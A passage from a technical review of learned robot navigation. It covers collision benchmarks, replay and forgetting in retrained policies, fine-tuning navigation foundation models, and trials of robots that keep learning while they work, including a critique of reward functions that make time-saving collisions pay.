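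Policies trained on one set of eight locations were an exception to the trend. They performed worse overall than the trend predicts, and in Kenya they got stuck spinning on the spot. Adding more locations fixed the problem. Extra training data can therefore make a policy worse at a given site, even when more data helps on average.

The 15% is also based on failed segments, not collisions. A segment counted as failed if the robot hit something and could not free itself, left the route and could not recover, or needed the operator to step in to prevent harm. If the robot bumped into a bin and drove on, the segment did not count as failed. For the policy with the most varied training, the most common failure was leaving the route, for example by taking a wrong turn.

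### Policies that learned the route

Suomela and colleagues also compared training on other places with training on the test site itself.

| Training data | Interventions per 100 m | Average distance to first failure |
|---|---|---|
| 3,600 hours from 153 other locations | 0.86 | 64 m |
| The same, plus 25 hours from each test site | 0.67 | 123 m |
| 25 hours from the test site only | 1.86 | 39 m |

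The policies trained only on their own site did worst. They had learned the route and tended to ignore the goal. In Wuhan, where the robot crosses the same central spot several times on the way to different goals, it often took the wrong branch. On the Kenyan route, which never visits a place twice, repeating the training route was an advantage. Unlike the policies with varied training, the single-site policies also did not avoid obstacles or stop for pedestrians.

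The average somewhat understates how well the local policies performed, because the Botswana policy drove straight ahead whatever it saw and completed no segment. Suomela and colleagues could not find out why. The pattern in Wuhan is still direct evidence that a policy can memorise a place. It also suggests that a hospital should be wary of a policy trained only on recordings of its own corridors, however long those recordings are.

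Adding local recordings to the large collection nearly doubled the average distance to the first failure but raised success rates only slightly. The tests do not show how much of that gain would remain if the site were rearranged.

### Collision rates indoors

Lee, Heo and colleagues built *RVN-Bench* (2026) to count collisions, which many navigation benchmarks leave out. It uses computer models of real interiors, with 800 for training and two sets of 50 unseen ones for testing. A simulated robot with a radius of 18 cm has to reach a series of goals 4 to 8 m apart using only a colour camera, and the first collision ends the run. Each test set has 1,000 runs.

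Some policies learned by imitating collision-free example paths. Others used reinforcement learning, in which the policy acts in the simulator and training strengthens behaviour that earns reward. Here, the policy earned reward for approaching the goal without hitting anything. The table gives collisions per kilometre for the training interiors and one of the unseen sets.

| Policy | Training interiors | Unseen interiors |
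|---|---|---|
| ViNT (imitation) | 442.3 | 465.4 |
| NoMaD (imitation) | 32.5 | 31.0 |
| NoMaD with added examples of collisions | 31.2 | 25.8 |
| DD-PPO (reinforcement learning) | 9.2 | 8.7 |
| DD-PPO with estimated distances | 3.5 | 3.6 |

Moving to unseen interiors made very little difference, and the other unseen set gave similar figures. Having trained on 800 interiors, the policies apparently did not depend on any one layout. Results differed far more between training methods. In *From Seeing to Experiencing*, He, Ma and colleagues (2025) suggest a likely reason that imitation does worse, which is that recorded examples rarely show how to recover from a mistake, so a policy learns little about what to do once it strays from the demonstrated path. They therefore add reinforcement learning, but retrain only some of the weights to limit catastrophic forgetting.

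Adding a separate frozen network that estimated the distance to each point in the image also reduced DD-PPO's collision rate in the unseen interiors, by 59%. True distances from the simulator halved the rate again, to 1.8 collisions per kilometre.

Even the best camera-only policy hit something about once every 280 m. At that rate, a delivery robot that drove 5 km a day would have about 18 collisions a day even if the layout never changed. For policies like these, the basic collision rate is a bigger problem than changes in layout.

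NoMaD collided far more often in real rooms than in simulation. Lee and colleagues put it on a Jackal, a small wheeled robot, and ran 20 trials for each of three training sets in an office and a house that the policy had not seen. The version trained in simulation had 196 collisions per kilometre, about one every 5 m and six times its rate in the unseen simulated interiors. The version trained on real recordings had 224, and the version trained on both had 191. If the first collision ended each trial, as in the simulator, each rate is based on at most 20 collisions, so the ranking of the three versions is uncertain. The sixfold gap between simulated and real rooms is less uncertain. The small effect of a new layout in simulation may therefore not carry over to real buildings, where lighting, surfaces and camera noise change along with the furniture.

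### A new place is not the same place a year later

Moving a robot to a new building is in one respect a harder test than environment drift, because walls, floors, lamps and furniture all change at once. A hospital corridor that gains a parking bay for beds keeps nearly everything else. A policy that works in 50 unseen interiors has handled larger changes in appearance than most corridors undergo in a year.

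In another respect the new building is easier, because the robot has no outdated information about it, such as where a chair used to stand. Success in unseen buildings is therefore weak evidence about a policy that was trained in the building where it works, as happens when operators add local recordings to the training set. To settle whether outdated information harms such a policy, researchers would need to train it in a building, rearrange the building and run the policy there again. Some simulated benchmarks change a home about which the robot already has information, but mainly to test maps and memories. Suomela and colleagues ran their local policies at the training sites on different dates, but nobody recorded what had changed there in between.

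Testing in a new place also misses the effects of the robot's ageing. Over a year of service, dust settles on the lens, a knock shifts the camera and the tyres wear. A freshly prepared robot in an unfamiliar office has none of these faults. The sensors can also drift at the same time as the surroundings change.

Short runs limit the evidence further. The successful runs of Yu and colleagues averaged 36 seconds. Runs in the data-scaling study took up to 30 minutes, but the 125 km was spread over many policies. Each policy drove four routes of 250 to 400 m three times, which adds up to only 3 to 5 km. If a policy had driven 4 km without a collision, and collisions occur independently at a constant rate, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate was below about 0.75 per kilometre. A hospital robot that drives 5 km a day could still have nearly four collisions a day.

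## Experiments on adding, replacing and replaying training examples

Engineers can update a learned component by adding new training examples to the old ones, replacing the old ones, or mixing the new examples with a sample of old ones from a replay memory. Researchers have compared these options on learned barrier functions and navigation policies. The robot experiments ran in simulation or for minutes at a time in real rooms, so they do not show how well repeated updates work over months of service.

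### Remembering the far side of an obstacle

A lidar measures only the side of an obstacle facing it, so a robot that learns an obstacle's shape while driving receives the shape in pieces. Long, Qian and colleagues (2020) tested what happens to the earlier pieces in *Learning Barrier Functions with Memory for Robust Safe Navigation*. Their simulated TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, had no map and trained one network for each obstacle it met. Given a point on the floor, the network outputs the distance to the obstacle's surface, positive outside and negative inside. This distance minus the robot's radius served as the barrier function.

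After each new scan, the software labels every point where a beam hit the obstacle with a distance of 0. It also adds a point on the same beam, a small distance δ in front of the surface, and labels it δ. It then builds the replay memory from the network's current estimate of the surface instead of from old scans. To do this, it finds points where the network outputs 0 or δ and randomly picks as many of them as there are new points. Finally, it trains the network on both sets, starting from the previous weights. Training reduces the average absolute error in distance, plus a penalty wherever the slope of the output differs from 1, because moving 1 cm straight away from a surface should raise the distance by 1 cm.

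Long and colleagues compared this method with training on the newest scan alone and with training on every scan so far. They used eight obstacle shapes, including a sofa and a table. After each run they checked the network at 500 points on the true surface, where its output should be zero.

| Training data at each update | Average error, eight shapes | Error on the worst shape |
|---|---|---|
| Newest scan only | 5.7 cm | 10.6 cm |
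| Newest scan and replayed points | 1.8 cm | 2.4 cm |
| All scans so far | 1.5 cm | 2.3 cm |

When trained on only the newest scan, the network fitted the side in view but lost accuracy on the sides it had learned earlier. Replay removed about nine-tenths of the extra error and kept the time per update steady at about 0.7 seconds, whereas training on all scans took longer with every new scan. Using a smaller network on a graphics processor brought the update time below 0.1 seconds.

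The remaining error still affected safety. A filter that treated the learned distances as exact failed to reach the goal in three of eight simulated rooms, sometimes because the robot crashed. A filter that allowed for errors in both the distance and its slope reached the goal in all eight, but Long and colleagues set that allowance by comparing the network with the obstacles' true shapes, which a robot in a real building would not know. The obstacles also did not move, so the replayed points stayed as accurate as the network's estimates had been when the robot first drove past.

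### What replay does when an obstacle moves

A short calculation shows the opposite danger. Suppose a network stores the clearance at each spot on a hospital floor, meaning the distance from that spot to the nearest obstacle. One spot used to be free, and the memory holds 100 examples that give its clearance as 0.8 m. A cabinet now touches the spot, and the robot has collected 25 new examples that give 0 m. A least-squares fit chooses the output y that minimises

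100·(y − 0.8)² + 25·(y − 0)²

The minimum is the weighted average, (100 × 0.8 + 25 × 0)/125 = 0.64 m. In the earlier example of a robot moving along a line, with α equal to 1 per second, a barrier value of 0.64 m lets the robot drive toward the cabinet at 0.64 m/s even when it is touching it. Training on the new examples alone would have given the correct answer of 0 m. Replay prevents forgetting, but it also keeps outdated examples in the training data, which caused the error here.

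More driving corrects the error slowly, since the robot needs 1,500 new examples of that one spot to bring the output down to 5 cm. If the software always trains on equal numbers of old and new examples, the output stays at 0.4 m until the old ones are deleted from the memory. A fit that minimises absolute error, as Long and colleagues' does, outputs the majority value instead of the average. It would output 0.8 m until the new examples outnumbered the old ones and then drop to 0 m.

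Their own network would probably fail less dangerously, because its replayed points all lie on or near an obstacle's surface and none record open floor further away. If someone moved the sofa, each update would regenerate the sofa's surface at its old position. A beam that now passes through that position adds no example there, so nothing in the training data would erase the old surface, and the robot would keep steering around empty floor.

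Old examples conflict with new ones only when the same input now has a different correct answer. This can happen when the input is a position on the floor, because the clearance there changes when furniture moves. A detector can replay old photographs without learning anything false, because a photograph of a chair still shows a chair after someone has moved it. A network trained on the currently measured gap to an obstacle can also replay old examples safely, because a gap of 0.8 m still means 0.8 m of clearance. Replay is therefore riskiest in components that have stored positions.

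*Class-Incremental Experience Replay for Continual Learning under Concept Drift* (2021) points out that most replay methods assume the correct label of a stored example never changes. They remove an example from memory only if another one represents the data better or adds more variety, so an example whose label is no longer correct can stay for a very long time.

### Rules for discarding examples

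The simplest rule is to treat the memory as a queue, in which each new example replaces the oldest. This eventually removes every outdated position, but it also removes rare examples that are still accurate, such as the one wheelchair the robot met last winter. *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Task-Free Federated Continual Forecasting via Two-Tier Replay* (2026), a forecasting study that did not involve robots, protects old examples by dividing the memory in two. One part is a queue of recent examples. The other holds typical examples from the original training period and never changes. The software draws replayed examples mainly from this fixed part. For a robot, that would protect the wheelchair example, but it would also preserve the position of any chair in the fixed part, even after the chair had moved.

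Some memories keep a random sample of all examples so far, regardless of age. *Motion Planning Networks* (Qureshi, Miao and colleagues, 2019) used this method, called reservoir sampling, to train a network that plans paths. Once a memory of M examples is full, the i-th example enters with probability M/i and replaces a randomly chosen old one. Suppose a robot has collected the same number of examples every day for 364 days in one layout and for one day in a new layout. A memory of 300 examples would then contain, on average, fewer than one from the new layout.

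A second approach discards examples that new evidence contradicts. *Holistic Continual Learning under Concept Drift with Adaptive Memory Realignment* (2025) combines a test for drift with a memory that replaces stored examples once drift has made them outdated. Its experiments used image classification, with drift produced mostly by altering the images. On a robot, wrongly deleting "occupied" examples would be more dangerous than wrongly deleting "free" ones. If a laser beam passes through a glass door and the software deletes the door's "occupied" examples, the robot may drive into the door. Deleting "free" examples because a visitor stood on a spot for a minute only causes some unnecessary detours. It would therefore make sense to accept a new obstacle after a few readings but to require many more before deleting an old one.

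Local forgetting deletes old examples only from places near the new ones. *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (2023) tested this in a simulated grid world with 256 distinct states, one part of which changed after the first phase of training. With queues, which drop the oldest examples first, the learning program failed to adapt fully at any of the sizes tested, from about 25,600 examples to 1.8 million. With the two largest queues, it came close to the best performance at first but then got worse. The paper attributes this to catastrophic forgetting as examples from the first phase drop out of the memory. With local forgetting and about 25,600 examples, the program adapted and stayed close to the best performance.

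Discarding by place works best of the three rules when a chair has moved, because it keeps the examples from the rest of the building. It requires the robot to know where it is, since a robot that is wrong about its position by a metre would delete true examples and keep false ones. It also cannot correct a place that the robot has not visited since the change, and software that updates maps has the same limitation.

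### Lifelong Learning for Navigation

In *A Lifelong Learning Approach to Mobile Robot Navigation*, Liu, Xiao and Stone (2020) tested forgetting on a real robot and counted collisions. Their method, Lifelong Learning for Navigation, trains a network to help a hand-designed local planner, the dynamic window approach. When this planner finds no feasible movement, it makes the robot slow down, turn on the spot or back up. This may happen at the same narrow gap on every trip, because the planner does not learn.

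In each environment the method works as follows.

1. The robot drives with the hand-designed planner. The software stores the last 300 pairs of situation and command. A situation consists of a laser scan and a point on the route 1 m ahead.
2. It looks at the pair in the middle of this recording, so that it can search both before and after it. If the forward speed was below 0.15 m/s, it counts the command as poor.
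3. It searches the recording for the most similar laser scan in which the command was good, and saves that pair as a training example. The network thus learns to do in the difficult situation what worked in a similar one nearby.
4. When the robot has finished with the environment, the software trains the network on the saved examples, under a constraint that protects earlier environments.
5. It then shrinks the memory of earlier environments to make room for the new examples.

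The constraint in step 4 is gradient episodic memory, a method from image classification. The gradient of the error is a list with one number for each weight, which gives how fast the error grows as that weight grows. Training moves the weights in the opposite direction. Let g be the gradient for the new examples and g_old the gradient for the stored examples from an earlier environment. The method requires

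⟨g, g_old⟩ ≥ 0

where the brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding the results. If the sum is negative, a small step that reduces the new error would increase the old one. The software then replaces g with the nearest list that meets the condition for every earlier environment. For a network with only two weights, take g = (3, −1) and g_old = (0, 1). The sum is −1, so the step is not allowed. The nearest permitted list is (3, 0), which still changes the first weight but leaves the second alone.

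The constraint does not protect against outdated examples, and it can be worse than ordinary replay. In the cabinet example, any change in the output from 0.8 m towards 0 m increases the error on the stored examples, so the constraint would block nearly all of the learning and leave the output at about 0.8 m, compared with 0.64 m under replay. Lifelong Learning for Navigation is less exposed to this problem because its input is a current laser scan, which changes when an obstacle moves.

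The memory holds 300 examples no matter how many environments the robot has visited. After the first environment, all 300 come from it. After the second, 150 come from each, and after the third, 100 come from each. When the software has to discard examples, it drops those whose scans least resembled the difficult situation they were meant to solve.

In use, the software calculates one command from the planner and one from the network. It carries out the planner's command if that would drive the robot steadily forward at 0.15 m/s or more, and the network's command otherwise. This limits the harm a bad update can do, because the network acts only where the planner is stuck. But the test checks speed, not safety, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it can select a bad learned command.

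### What the trials of Lifelong Learning for Navigation found

In simulation, Liu and colleagues ran 198 trials in three environments and measured travel time. Trips became faster as the network trained on more driving in an environment. Without the constraint, the network learned each new environment faster but then did worse in the earlier ones, whereas with it the network kept its earlier performance.

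The physical trials used a Jackal robot, which did all its computing on board. The robot drove through each of three environments five times with each method, for 60 trials in total. "Trained in sequence" refers to one network trained on each environment in turn, without the constraint or the stored examples. For the last row, the robot used a separate copy of that network for each environment, saved immediately after training there.

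| Method | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Environment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-designed planner only | 38 s, 0 collisions | 28 s, 1 collision | 40 s, 1 collision |
| Trained in sequence | 39 s, 3 collisions | 49 s, 4 collisions | 21 s, 0 collisions |
| Lifelong Learning for Navigation | 28 s, 0 collisions | 20 s, 0 collisions | 22 s, 0 collisions |
| Separate copy for each environment | 30 s, 0 collisions | 23 s, 0 collisions | 21 s, 0 collisions |

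The network trained on the environments in sequence had no collisions in the newest environment and seven in the two older ones. Copies saved before the later training had no collisions in the older environments, so the later training very probably caused the seven. Testing the updated network only in the newest environment would have missed them.

Lifelong Learning for Navigation had no collisions in 15 runs, which is compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 18%. The hand-designed planner had two collisions, and this difference could be due to chance.

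Liu and colleagues state in a footnote that by "lifelong" they mean learning with growing experience across environments, not navigating for a long time. They deliberately made the three environments very different to magnify the effect of forgetting. The robot returned to the same three layouts it had trained in, and during training a person told the software which environment it was in. The trials are good evidence that careless retraining can cause collisions in places a robot used to handle, but they do not test whether the method works when one of those places changes.

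### A drone that learns one corridor after another

A building that changes gradually gives no signal that a new environment has begun. Aljundi, Kelchtermans and Tuytelaars (2018), in *Task-Free Continual Learning*, designed a method that does not need one. When the training error is low and steady, the software assumes that the network has learned something worth keeping and estimates how strongly the network's output depends on each weight. Later training then adds a penalty for changing the important weights:

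(λ/2)·Σ Ωᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ is a weight, θᵢ* is its value at the time of the estimate, Ωᵢ is its importance, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The software also replays a small memory of difficult examples (40 in the simulated flights). When the memory is full, the software drops the easiest examples first, regardless of their age.

They tested this on a simulated drone flying through a series of corridors with different textures, obstacles and turns. A hand-written program steered towards the most free space, as measured by a laser, and a network learned to choose the same direction (one of three) from a single camera image. In a sequence of four corridors, the network without the penalty tended to forget the early ones. After a sequence of ten, which took about 20 minutes of flying, its total accuracy was 70%, compared with 80% for the network with the penalty.

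Accuracy here is the share of images for which the network chose the same direction as the program. It doesn't measure how often flights are safe, since some disagreements are harmless and others would lead to hitting a wall. Aljundi and colleagues counted collisions only in a small arena where a real TurtleBot drove around one large yellow object. Each network trained for about 20 minutes, and collisions fell faster with the penalty than without it. The arena never changed, so the penalty helped by making training more stable rather than by handling drift in the environment.

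They also warn that protecting old abilities can slow learning from new data, especially when the new data is more informative. A hospital would face this trade-off after a refit. Their memory rule could make it worse because it keeps the examples with the largest errors. If the correct answer for an input changes, the old example will have a large error once the network has learned the new answer, so the software is likely to keep it.

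### Fine-tuning navigation foundation models

Later experiments fine-tuned navigation foundation models, which are much larger networks. In the COMPASS trials, fine-tuning greatly raised the success rate in a test hall. Toyota researchers Nakaoka, Kanai and Tanaka (2026) got the opposite result in *D-CLING*. They started with NoMaD, which steers using a camera and a series of stored pictures of the route. They fine-tuned it on about three hours of driving in a large office, then ran it there on the same type of robot.

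The proposed method, D-CLING, freezes the original network and trains a copy alongside it. The copy also receives an estimate of the distance to each point in the image. The connections from the copy to the original start at zero, so the combined network initially gives the same output as the original, and training gradually adds corrections.

The first test was a corridor with a stationary box. The second was a corridor with a chair in the middle that was missing from the stored pictures of the route. The third was a 50 m route through the office. One of the methods compared was early fusion, a common way of feeding distance estimates into a network.

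| Version | Box avoided, 10 runs | Unmapped chair avoided, 10 runs | Interventions per run, 50 m route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original NoMaD | 50% | 0% | 2.6 |
| All weights fine-tuned | 30% | 10% | 3.2 |
| Early fusion of distances | 40% | 0% | 4.4 |
| D-CLING | 70% | 60% | 1.2 |

The drop from 50% to 30% is only two runs in ten and could easily be chance. The result with the chair is more reliable, and it resembles environment drift more closely because the chair appeared after the route was recorded. Even D-CLING failed in four of the ten runs with the chair. In one kind of failure, the robot steered around an obstacle, lost sight of it and turned back into it. The network uses only the current image and the last three, so it has no record of an obstacle that has left those images.

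Nakaoka and colleagues attribute the poor results of ordinary fine-tuning to catastrophic forgetting. As evidence, they had each version of the network predict the robot's next eight positions in recordings from the office and from four older datasets. After full fine-tuning, the error in the last position rose by 4% to 59% on the four old datasets, although the average error over all eight positions fell on three of them. The errors also rose on the office recordings, the type of data used for fine-tuning, where the error in the last position went from 2.16 to 5.48. Forgetting alone would make a network worse on old data and better on new data, so the fine-tuning itself seems to have gone wrong. The experiment does not show how much of the damage was forgetting.

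Preserving the original weights was also not enough for the robot to handle an obstacle arrangement missing from the training data. When Nakaoka and colleagues removed only the distance estimates from D-CLING, the robot passed three obstacles arranged in a zigzag in 10% of runs, compared with 100% for the full method. Much of D-CLING's advantage in this test came from better information about where the obstacles were.

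Sheng, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, give clearer evidence on which weights to update. They fine-tuned NavDP, another navigation foundation model, by reinforcement learning in simulated homes. At each step, the model generates 16 paths, and the software scores them on a small grid built from the current depth image. Paths gain points for progress and lose points for touching or nearly touching obstacles. Training then makes the better-scoring paths more likely.

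They froze the layers that process images and the first 11 of the 16 layers that generate paths, which left 6.8% of the weights trainable. They tested each version on 1,111 tasks in homes that were not in the training set.

| Weights updated | Success in unseen homes |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 52.0% |
| All | 52.0% ± 6.6 points |
| Last five path layers and output layer | 58.7% ± 1.4 points |
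| Last two path layers | 57.3% ± 1.4 points |

Updating the whole model gave no improvement on average, and the results varied much more between repeats, so a single update could make the robot better or worse. In other simulated scenes, which contained plain cylinders and cubes instead of furniture, the partly frozen version succeeded in 90.1% of tasks and the original in 88.1%. That suggests the update did not damage the model's ability to avoid unfamiliar shapes, though Sheng and colleagues did not retest the model on its original training tasks.

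They also ran the partly frozen version on a four-legged robot without further training. They moved the chairs and boxes before every trial and counted any collision as a failure. It succeeded in 14 of 20 trials and the original in 10, a difference that could be due to chance. Moving the obstacles was a good test of whether the robot relied on its current images, but it could not show whether the model used outdated obstacle positions from training, because the model had never trained in those rooms.

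### Counting the hazards that an update loses

All of these studies compare versions by an average, such as a success rate or a mean error, and an average can improve while the robot loses the ability to handle particular hazards. Suppose engineers test two versions of a hospital robot's obstacle detector on the same 10,000 encounters with obstacles. The old version misses 200 and the updated version misses 150.

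| | Updated version detects | Updated version misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version detects | 9,740 | 60 | 9,800 |
| Old version misses | 110 | 90 | 200 |
| Total | 9,850 | 150 | 10,000 |

The update fixed 110 misses but introduced 60 new ones, which are safety regressions. The number of regressions cannot be determined from the totals alone, because a fall from 200 misses to 150 could include anywhere from 0 to 150 new misses.

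How serious the 60 misses are depends on which obstacles were missed. If they were a random mixture of objects in poor light, the hospital might reasonably accept the update. If all 60 were wheelchairs and the test included 80 wheelchairs, the updated detector misses at least three-quarters of the wheelchairs. Staff who have watched the robot stop for wheelchairs for a year would have no reason to expect this.

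Measures of forgetting can overlook such losses. Qureshi and colleagues define backward transfer as the success rate on old problems after an update minus the success rate before it. On these 10,000 encounters it would be +0.5 percentage points, which would suggest that the update did no harm. Gradient episodic memory limits the average error over a set of stored examples, so the error on one example can rise if the errors on others fall.

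To find regressions in a detector, engineers can run the old and new versions on the same recordings and inspect every obstacle that only the old version found. Rare hazards need separate tests because a random sample contains so few of them. To show a miss rate below 1% for wheelchairs, the detector has to find about 300 of them without a miss. If wheelchairs make up one encounter in 100, a random sample would need about 30,000 encounters to include that many. A dedicated collection for each hazard needs far fewer recordings, and engineers can reuse it after every update, including any that safety rules require them to resubmit for approval. Robots that retrain while working would need to run this comparison automatically before using the new version.

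Two versions of a navigation policy are harder to compare, because different commands take the robot to different places and the versions soon face different situations. Engineers then have to repeat whole runs in simulation or in the building. Ten runs per test, as in the D-CLING trials, would reveal only the largest regressions.

For a detector, the hospital could also run the old version alongside the new one and have the robot treat an obstacle as present if either detects it. In the example, the robot would then miss only the 90 obstacles that both versions miss. It would need more computing power, and it would stop for false alarms from either version.

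## Trials of robots that keep learning while they work

Some robots update their own weights as they work, without engineers retraining them. A hospital robot that did this might adapt to a rearranged ward within hours, but it would be driving with a policy that nobody had tested in its current form, and it might have to hit an obstacle before learning to avoid it. The trials described here are research projects with learned policies or controllers. Where their length is known, they lasted minutes or hours at each site.

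### Learning without a driver to copy

Most navigation foundation models learn by imitating the commands of whoever drove the robot in the recordings. Once the robot works alone, nobody supplies correct commands, so it has nothing new to imitate. In *Lifelong Autonomous Improvement of Navigation Foundation Models in the Wild*, Stachowicz, Ignatova and Levine (2025) therefore trained their model, LiReN, by reinforcement learning from the start.

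The first stage is offline reinforcement learning, which uses existing recordings from other robots and does not let the new policy drive. In its usual form, a network learns to estimate Q(s, a), the total future reward to expect after command a in situation s. For a recorded step that earned reward r and led to situation s′, the estimate should satisfy

Q(s, a) = r + γ·max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)

where γ is slightly below 1, so that later rewards count for less. If hitting a trolley earns −1 and γ is 0.99, a command that makes the hit unavoidable three steps later gets a value of about −0.97. The policy can therefore learn to turn away while there is still room.

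In the second stage, the robot works at its new site while the software keeps training with rewards from the robot's own driving. Stachowicz and colleagues believe LiReN is the first navigation foundation model to fine-tune itself on data it gathered autonomously in open-world settings.

UC Berkeley's *LiReN* project page reports that the robot occasionally hit low-contrast obstacles before this fine-tuning and drove without collisions afterwards. Fresh sensor data alone does not solve this sort of hazard, which is similar to the foam seat the colour of the floor. The page gives no collision counts, hours or distance, and occasional collisions can disappear by luck. A robot that hits something on one trip in 20 has a 60% chance of completing ten trips without a collision even if it learns nothing. That chance falls below 5% only after 59 trips.

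### Protecting the robot while it practises

A supervisor program controls when the LiReN policy drives. The supervisor is a finite state machine, which switches between a few modes by fixed rules. The complete system also selects goals, manages the battery, enforces keep-out zones and runs a recovery behaviour when the robot gets into difficulty. Training runs separately from driving, so the robot need not stop for each update. Goal selection also affects learning, because a robot that repeats one easy route collects little useful experience.

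Keep-out zones work well for permanent hazards such as a staircase, but they are stored positions, so they do not protect against a trolley parked in a permitted corridor. A recovery behaviour helps after something has gone wrong. Neither prevents the first collision with a new kind of obstacle, which is the event the policy would learn from. In a hospital, that first collision might be with a patient, so the robot would need a separate safety scanner or a low speed while it learned.

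In *SELFI*, Hirose, Shah and colleagues (2025) studied online learning around pedestrians, with people intervening when necessary. They first trained the policy offline on a model-based objective, which scores the predicted results of the robot's commands. Online reinforcement learning then estimates Q-values from what actually happened. SELFI includes the offline objective in these Q-values, which makes learning more stable. This helps most at the start, when the robot has too little experience at the site to estimate them reliably from that alone.

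After fine-tuning in several real environments, the robot avoided collisions better and needed fewer interventions. Hirose and colleagues report that it learned to react to pedestrians in advance, to avoid small and transparent objects, and to keep off uneven floors. Participants in a user study also rated its behaviour as more socially compliant. A laser scanner can miss glass, so learning to avoid transparent objects may add protection that a standard hand-designed system lacks.

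The number of interventions is an imperfect measure of safety. A cautious supervisor stops the robot early and records many interventions and no collisions. If the supervisor comes to trust the robot and waits longer before stepping in, the count can fall without any change in the policy. Trials need to report both collisions and interventions, and use the same rule for stepping in before and after learning.

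A hand-designed planner can also limit the damage from a bad update, as it did in Liu and colleagues' method. Retesting the policy in earlier environments, as they did, is just as necessary when the policy updates itself.

### A robot that generates its own tasks

Yin, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *AllDayNav*, gave a robot dog a much larger policy, built on a language model with about seven billion weights. They first trained it by imitation on 50,000 simulated trips. At a new site, the robot explores and stores pictures, each with a written description and a timestamp. A second model reads the descriptions and writes instructions in batches of 50, such as "Go to the red sofa". The software picks one, retrieves a matching picture as the goal, and updates the policy according to how well the robot does.

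The updates use conservative Q-learning, a version of the Q method above that lowers the estimated value of commands unlike those in the data. Without it, the network may overestimate a command because the data contain no examples of that command failing. Another term trains the policy to imitate the robot's own successful runs.

Yin and colleagues tested the robot at three real sites, using the same 100 instructions at each stage of learning at a site.

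| Site | Success before learning | Success after learning | Steps per run, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 58% | 96% | 180 and 97 |
| Living room | 60% | 97% | 212 and 90 |
| Home | 49% | 87% | 232 and 118 |

These gains are too large to be chance. The claim of success "approaching 100%" holds for the five simulated scenes, where the final rates were 96% to 99%, and for two of the real sites. But in the home, the robot still failed on 13 of 100 instructions.

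The text does not give the total hours or distance for the real trials. The robot's stated operating speed suggests that it makes five decisions a second. If each step is one decision, the tests at the four reported stages add up to about ten hours of driving across the three sites, or three to four hours per site, not counting exploration and training. The trial is long for a study of this kind, but it does not show how the robot would perform over months of work.

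The results also show little about obstacle avoidance. A run counts as a success if the robot stops within 300 steps at a place that looks enough like the goal picture, even if it hit something on the way. Yin and colleagues do not report how many collisions or interventions occurred. The robot also carried a lidar for obstacle avoidance, while the learned policy received only camera images, so even a complete absence of collisions would not have shown that the policy had learned to avoid obstacles. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that nothing explicitly constrains the robot's exploration for safety-critical settings.

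Yin and colleagues also do not report taking the robot back to the laboratory after it had learned the home, so the trial does not test for forgetting.

### A sudden change of scene

The claim that AllDayNav adapts to change rests on a simulation. Yin and colleagues let the policy learn one scene until its success rate levelled off, then changed the scene suddenly and let the policy keep learning. Success on its self-generated tasks fell from 98.9% to 68.5%, then recovered to 96.4%. The average run lengthened from 83 steps to 122, then returned to 83. A version whose memory was cleared after every run did not recover.

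The recovery is good evidence that online learning can repair a policy after the robot's surroundings change. The change seems to have wiped out most of the policy's gains from training, since its success rate early in training was 71.2%. The true drop was probably deeper, because these figures are moving averages that still include some runs from before the change. For a hospital, the period between the change and the recovery matters most, and Yin and colleagues do not count collisions during it. They also do not describe what they changed, so the test may have involved anything from moved furniture to a different layout.

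Their rule for updating the picture memory could cause problems after a smaller change. When a new picture closely resembles a stored one, it replaces the stored one only if it fits the stored picture's description better. Suppose a stored picture is described as "corridor with a chair by the door", and a cleaner removes the chair. The new picture fits that description worse, so the software keeps the outdated one. If the corridor looks very different, the software adds the new picture but still does not delete the old one. An outdated goal picture would mostly waste time by sending the robot to look for a missing chair, but the same rule would be dangerous in a memory of obstacle positions.

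### What the reward measures

Reinforcement learning improves whatever the reward measures, and AllDayNav's reward mainly measures arrival. The robot earns 10 points for stopping at a place that matches the goal picture and up to 6 for getting close. It loses 0.01 points for each step and 0.1 for each detected collision, the same penalty as for ten extra steps.

Discounting makes collisions that save time more rewarding. Yin and colleagues set γ to 0.99, so each step of delay reduces the value of the arrival reward by 1%. When the goal is about 100 steps away, arriving three steps sooner is worth about 0.12 points, even without the points for getting closer to the goal. Bumping into a trolley to save three steps would therefore raise the robot's score.

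Averaging makes the problem even harder to see. Suppose an update raises a robot's success rate from 90% to 97% while its collisions rise from 5 to 50 per 1,000 trips. Before discounting, the additional arrivals add 0.7 points per trip, and the additional collisions subtract 0.0045. The gain is about 150 times the loss, so the score rises even though the robot hits things ten times as often. The imitation term could add to this, because a run that reached the goal after a bump still counts as a successful example to copy.

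A larger collision penalty would help, but only for collisions that the robot detects. Yin and colleagues do not explain how the real robot detects them. A robot that brushes a patient's sleeve without registering the contact would receive no penalty.

Even with a perfect detector, a robot would collect few examples of a rare hazard. If a robot makes 50 trips a day and one type of obstacle causes a collision once in 10,000 trips, the robot gets one example about every 200 days. Online learning can correct frequent mistakes quickly, but correcting rare ones requires deliberate tests or data from many robots.

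Success and collisions sometimes improve together. He et al. used reinforcement learning to retrain only the part of ViNT that outputs commands, again in simulation. The success rate rose from 27% to 39%, the average share of the route completed rose from 31% to 55%, and the collision cost fell from 2.01 to 1.41. A robot that gets further has more chances to hit something, so the raw cost can understate the improvement. If the cost adds up over a run, the cost per completed route fell by about 60%, twice the fall in the raw figure. In the COMPASS trials, by contrast, the version with the higher success rate also had more collisions. Collisions therefore have to be measured separately from success, and relative to the distance travelled.

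### Rounds of self-improvement on recorded drives

A robot can practise without real collisions in a world model, a network that predicts the video the robot would see after a given movement. *RIWANav* (Xie, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) used a world model and recorded drives to improve a policy for city streets in repeated rounds. The robot does not learn while it works.

In each round, the policy proposes four paths from a recorded situation. The world model predicts eight seconds of video for each, a scoring function rates the results, and training makes the better paths more likely. The software then retrains the world model using the improved policy's proposals that stay close to what the original traveller did, paired with the real video of what followed. It favours proposals that differ from the original policy's behaviour and those whose results the world model predicts poorly.

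Xie and colleagues tested each variant on routes that were not in the training data, repeating the reinforcement-learning runs three times.

| Training | Success on unseen routes |
|---|---|
| Imitation only | 67.9% |
| Reinforcement learning without predicted video | 70.6% |
| With a frozen world model | 80.3% |
| World model retrained on the original drives | 78.2% |
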